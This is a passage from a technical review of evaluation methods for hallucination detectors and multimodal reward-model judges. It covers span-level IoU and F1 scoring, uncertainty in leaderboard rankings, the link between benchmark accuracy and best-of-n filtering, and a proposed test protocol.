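where A is the share of clean answers that it leaves unmarked and B is its average IoU on answers with errors. Only B measures how well it locates hallucinations.

*SpanCalib-VLM* reports both parts for its detector on 379 English validation answers. The figures imply that about 27% of these answers were clean.

| Threshold for marking a character | IoU on answers with errors (B) | Clean answers left unmarked (A) | Overall IoU |
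|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.217 | 0.854 | 0.390 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.196 | 0.913 | 0.391 |
| 0.50 | 0.065 | 0.990 | 0.317 |
| Marks nothing (calculated) | 0 | 1 | 0.272 |

At the middle setting, clean answers contribute 0.272 × 0.913 = 0.248 to the overall score, and answers with errors contribute 0.728 × 0.196 = 0.143. Credit for marking nothing in clean answers therefore makes up 63% of the overall score. Raising the threshold to 0.50 cuts the detector's IoU on real errors by two-thirds but lowers the overall score by only 19%.

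The credit also makes scores from different test sets hard to compare. This detector's IoU fell from 0.391 in validation to 0.255 on the English test set, where only 15.5% of the answers are clean. If A and B had stayed the same, the overall score would still have fallen to 0.307, so the different mix of answers could account for about 60% of the drop. The detector's developers attribute the drop to the difficulty of applying its thresholds to new data.

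Vázquez and colleagues list a paper by Harish (2026), *Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing*. That credit can't be half of the score for every system, because it can't exceed the proportion of clean answers. The last column below gives the upper limit for the entrant with the best IoU in each language.

| Language | Clean answers | Answers that systems left unmarked | Best IoU | Largest possible share from clean answers |
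|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.5% | 31.8% | 0.486 | 32% |
| French | 16.8% | 30.7% | 0.514 | 33% |
| Italian | 16.3% | 32.9% | 0.490 | 33% |
| Chinese | 25.5% | 46.0% | 0.534 | 48% |

The share can be much larger for weaker systems. In English, it can reach half for any system with an IoU of 0.31 or less.

Systems leave far more answers unmarked than the annotators do, and the scoring rule may encourage this. Suppose a detector estimates that an answer is clean with probability p, and that its marks would have an average IoU of q if the answer contains an error. Marking nothing earns p on average, and marking earns (1 − p) × q. Marking nothing is therefore the better choice whenever

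p > q / (1 + q)

If q is 0.3, the limit is 0.23. A detector that assigns a 75% probability to an answer containing an error then maximises its score by leaving the answer unmarked, although a user would want a warning. Vázquez and colleagues suggest adding a measure for clean answers, so that IoU could cover only the answers with errors.

### Choosing a measure

Pooling is another way to remove the credit. For HalluWord, Shi and colleagues add up the correct marks, false alarms and misses over all of a model's answers before they compute F1. A clean answer then adds nothing if it has no marks, and any false alarm in it lowers precision. One drawback is that an answer with 40 false words counts as much as 40 answers with one false word each.

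They also fix the list of words in advance, leaving out ordinary punctuation, and convert every detector's output to that list. Otherwise, a detector that splits "banana" into three tokens could gain or lose three times as much from that word as one that keeps it whole.

*SHAM-Bench* (2026), a span-level benchmark that covers several tasks, computes F1 on the false tokens so that the many correct ones do not inflate the score. It says IoU should rank systems similarly, because each metric can be calculated from the other for the same set of marks. The rankings do match for a single answer or for pooled counts, but they can differ when scores are averaged across answers. For example, a detector with an IoU of 1 on one answer and 0 on another has an average IoU and an average F1 of 0.50. A detector with an IoU of 0.45 on both answers has a lower average IoU (0.45) but a higher average F1 (0.62).

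The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of detector. When one annotator's marks lay inside the others' wider marks, Belikova and Rykov got scores of 0.03 for exact matches, 0.50 on IoU and 1.00 on their lenient measure. Marking one character per false span earns a perfect score on the lenient measure but only 0.03 on IoU. Developers who use the lenient measure should therefore report IoU or F1 as well.

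### How certain a ranking is

A different sample of test answers might put the same systems in a different order. Vázquez and colleagues measured this with bootstrap resampling. They ranked all the systems on each of 25,000 random draws of answers from the test set, with repeats allowed. TÜRKSAT, which ranked first in English on correlation by error type, had a mean rank of 2.9, and its rank fell between 1 and 10 in 95% of the draws. The runner-up finished ahead of it in 45% of them.

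These intervals are surprisingly wide. The baseline that marks nothing scores 0 or 1 on each of the 1,201 English answers and averages 0.155. Ordinary resampling of that many answers would give a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.18. The published interval runs from 0.03 to 0.30, a width you would expect from fewer than 30 answers. Several answers can share an image, which makes the true uncertainty larger than ordinary resampling would show, but probably not this much larger. The published rank intervals may therefore exaggerate how unstable the order is.

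A rough calculation shows which differences are likely to be real. Suppose the gap between two systems' scores on an answer has a standard deviation of 0.4. The average gap over 1,201 answers then has a standard error of 0.4 / √1201, or about 0.012. TÜRKSAT's lead of 0.008 over the runner-up could easily be due to chance, but its lead of 0.109 over the tenth system is very unlikely to be.

Choosing the best of several attempts adds a further error. The English leaderboard shows each team's best system, and the teams made 208 English submissions, about eight each. If a team enters eight equally good versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best will score about 0.014 too high on average, which is more than TÜRKSAT's lead.

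In a comparison of two judges on preference pairs, only the pairs that exactly one judge gets right affect the result. If there are D such pairs and the judges are equally good, the difference in their number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about √D. MJ1 beat Gemini 3 Pro by about 28 of the 4,000 pairs. If the two judges differed on 20% of the pairs, D would be 800 and √D about 28, so the lead would be no larger than a typical chance difference.

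### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

VL-RewardBench reports a correlation above 0.9 between judges' accuracy on the benchmark and their results as best-of-n filters on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions about images. Multimodal RewardBench 2 also reports a strong correlation with best-of-n results. These findings are good evidence that a judge with a much higher benchmark score is usually a better filter. They are weaker evidence about judges with similar scores, or about hallucinations in open-ended descriptions, which have no answer key.

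Li, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on three preference datasets, and their results show that a reward model can be more accurate without being more useful. This table gives each model's accuracy and the change in each score when the model was used to choose among 64 answers.

| Training data | Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other two datasets | MMHal-Bench | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
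|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 79.3% | +0.44 | +7.2 | +5.6 |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 71.3% | +0.29 | −0.2 | −3.5 |
| POVID | 100.0% | 53.9% | +0.17 | −3.7 | +3.3 |

The model with perfect accuracy on its own dataset gave the smallest improvement on MMHal-Bench, the hallucination test. Ranking the three models by accuracy on the other datasets matched their order on MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench, but not on MM-Vet. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but the results favour testing a judge on datasets other than its own.

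VL-GenRM is a milder case, since it did well on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs but helped only slightly as a filter.

One reason for such gaps is that a rare mistake has little effect on pair accuracy but can often determine which answer best-of-n filtering keeps. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers are vague, such as "There is some fruit", and a judge always scores these above specific, correct answers. Only 9.5% of random pairs contain exactly one vague answer, so the judge could still be right on about 90% of pairs. But it would choose a vague answer from 96% of samples of 64 answers, and from 19% of samples of four.

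Developers who plan to use a judge to filter answers should test it with as many candidate answers as it will choose from in use. They can compare the answers it chooses with randomly selected ones, counting both false claims and correct details. If they use the judge to train a policy, they should repeat the comparison on the trained policy's answers.

### A test protocol

The evidence supports the following steps for a new judge.

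1. **Use answers from unseen models.** At least two models that contributed nothing to the training data should write the test answers, including a recent one from a different model family, which HalluWord's test lacked.
2. **Use unseen images.** No test image, or resized copy of one, should appear in training. Data from a source that the training set did not use are better still.
3. **Include clean answers, and score them separately.** Their share should be close to that in everyday use. The developer should report the share of clean answers with a false alarm next to the IoU or F1 on answers with errors. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 10% to within 3 percentage points takes about 400 clean answers.
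4. **Repeat the test without the image and with a wrong one.** If the scores barely change, the judge is relying on the text. A model trained without images gives a stricter comparison.
5. **Swap the order of the answers.** For judges that compare two answers, a pair should count as correct only if the judge is right in both orders.
6. **Report results by error type.** In English, the entrant NSU TEAM came 10th on plain correlation but 20th when the error type also had to match. About 100 true spans per type are enough to estimate recall to within 10 percentage points.
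7. **Give intervals for differences between judges.** Each resample should draw whole images, with all their answers, and score both judges on the same draw. The developer should choose the version to report before using the test set, or keep a second test set for the final score.
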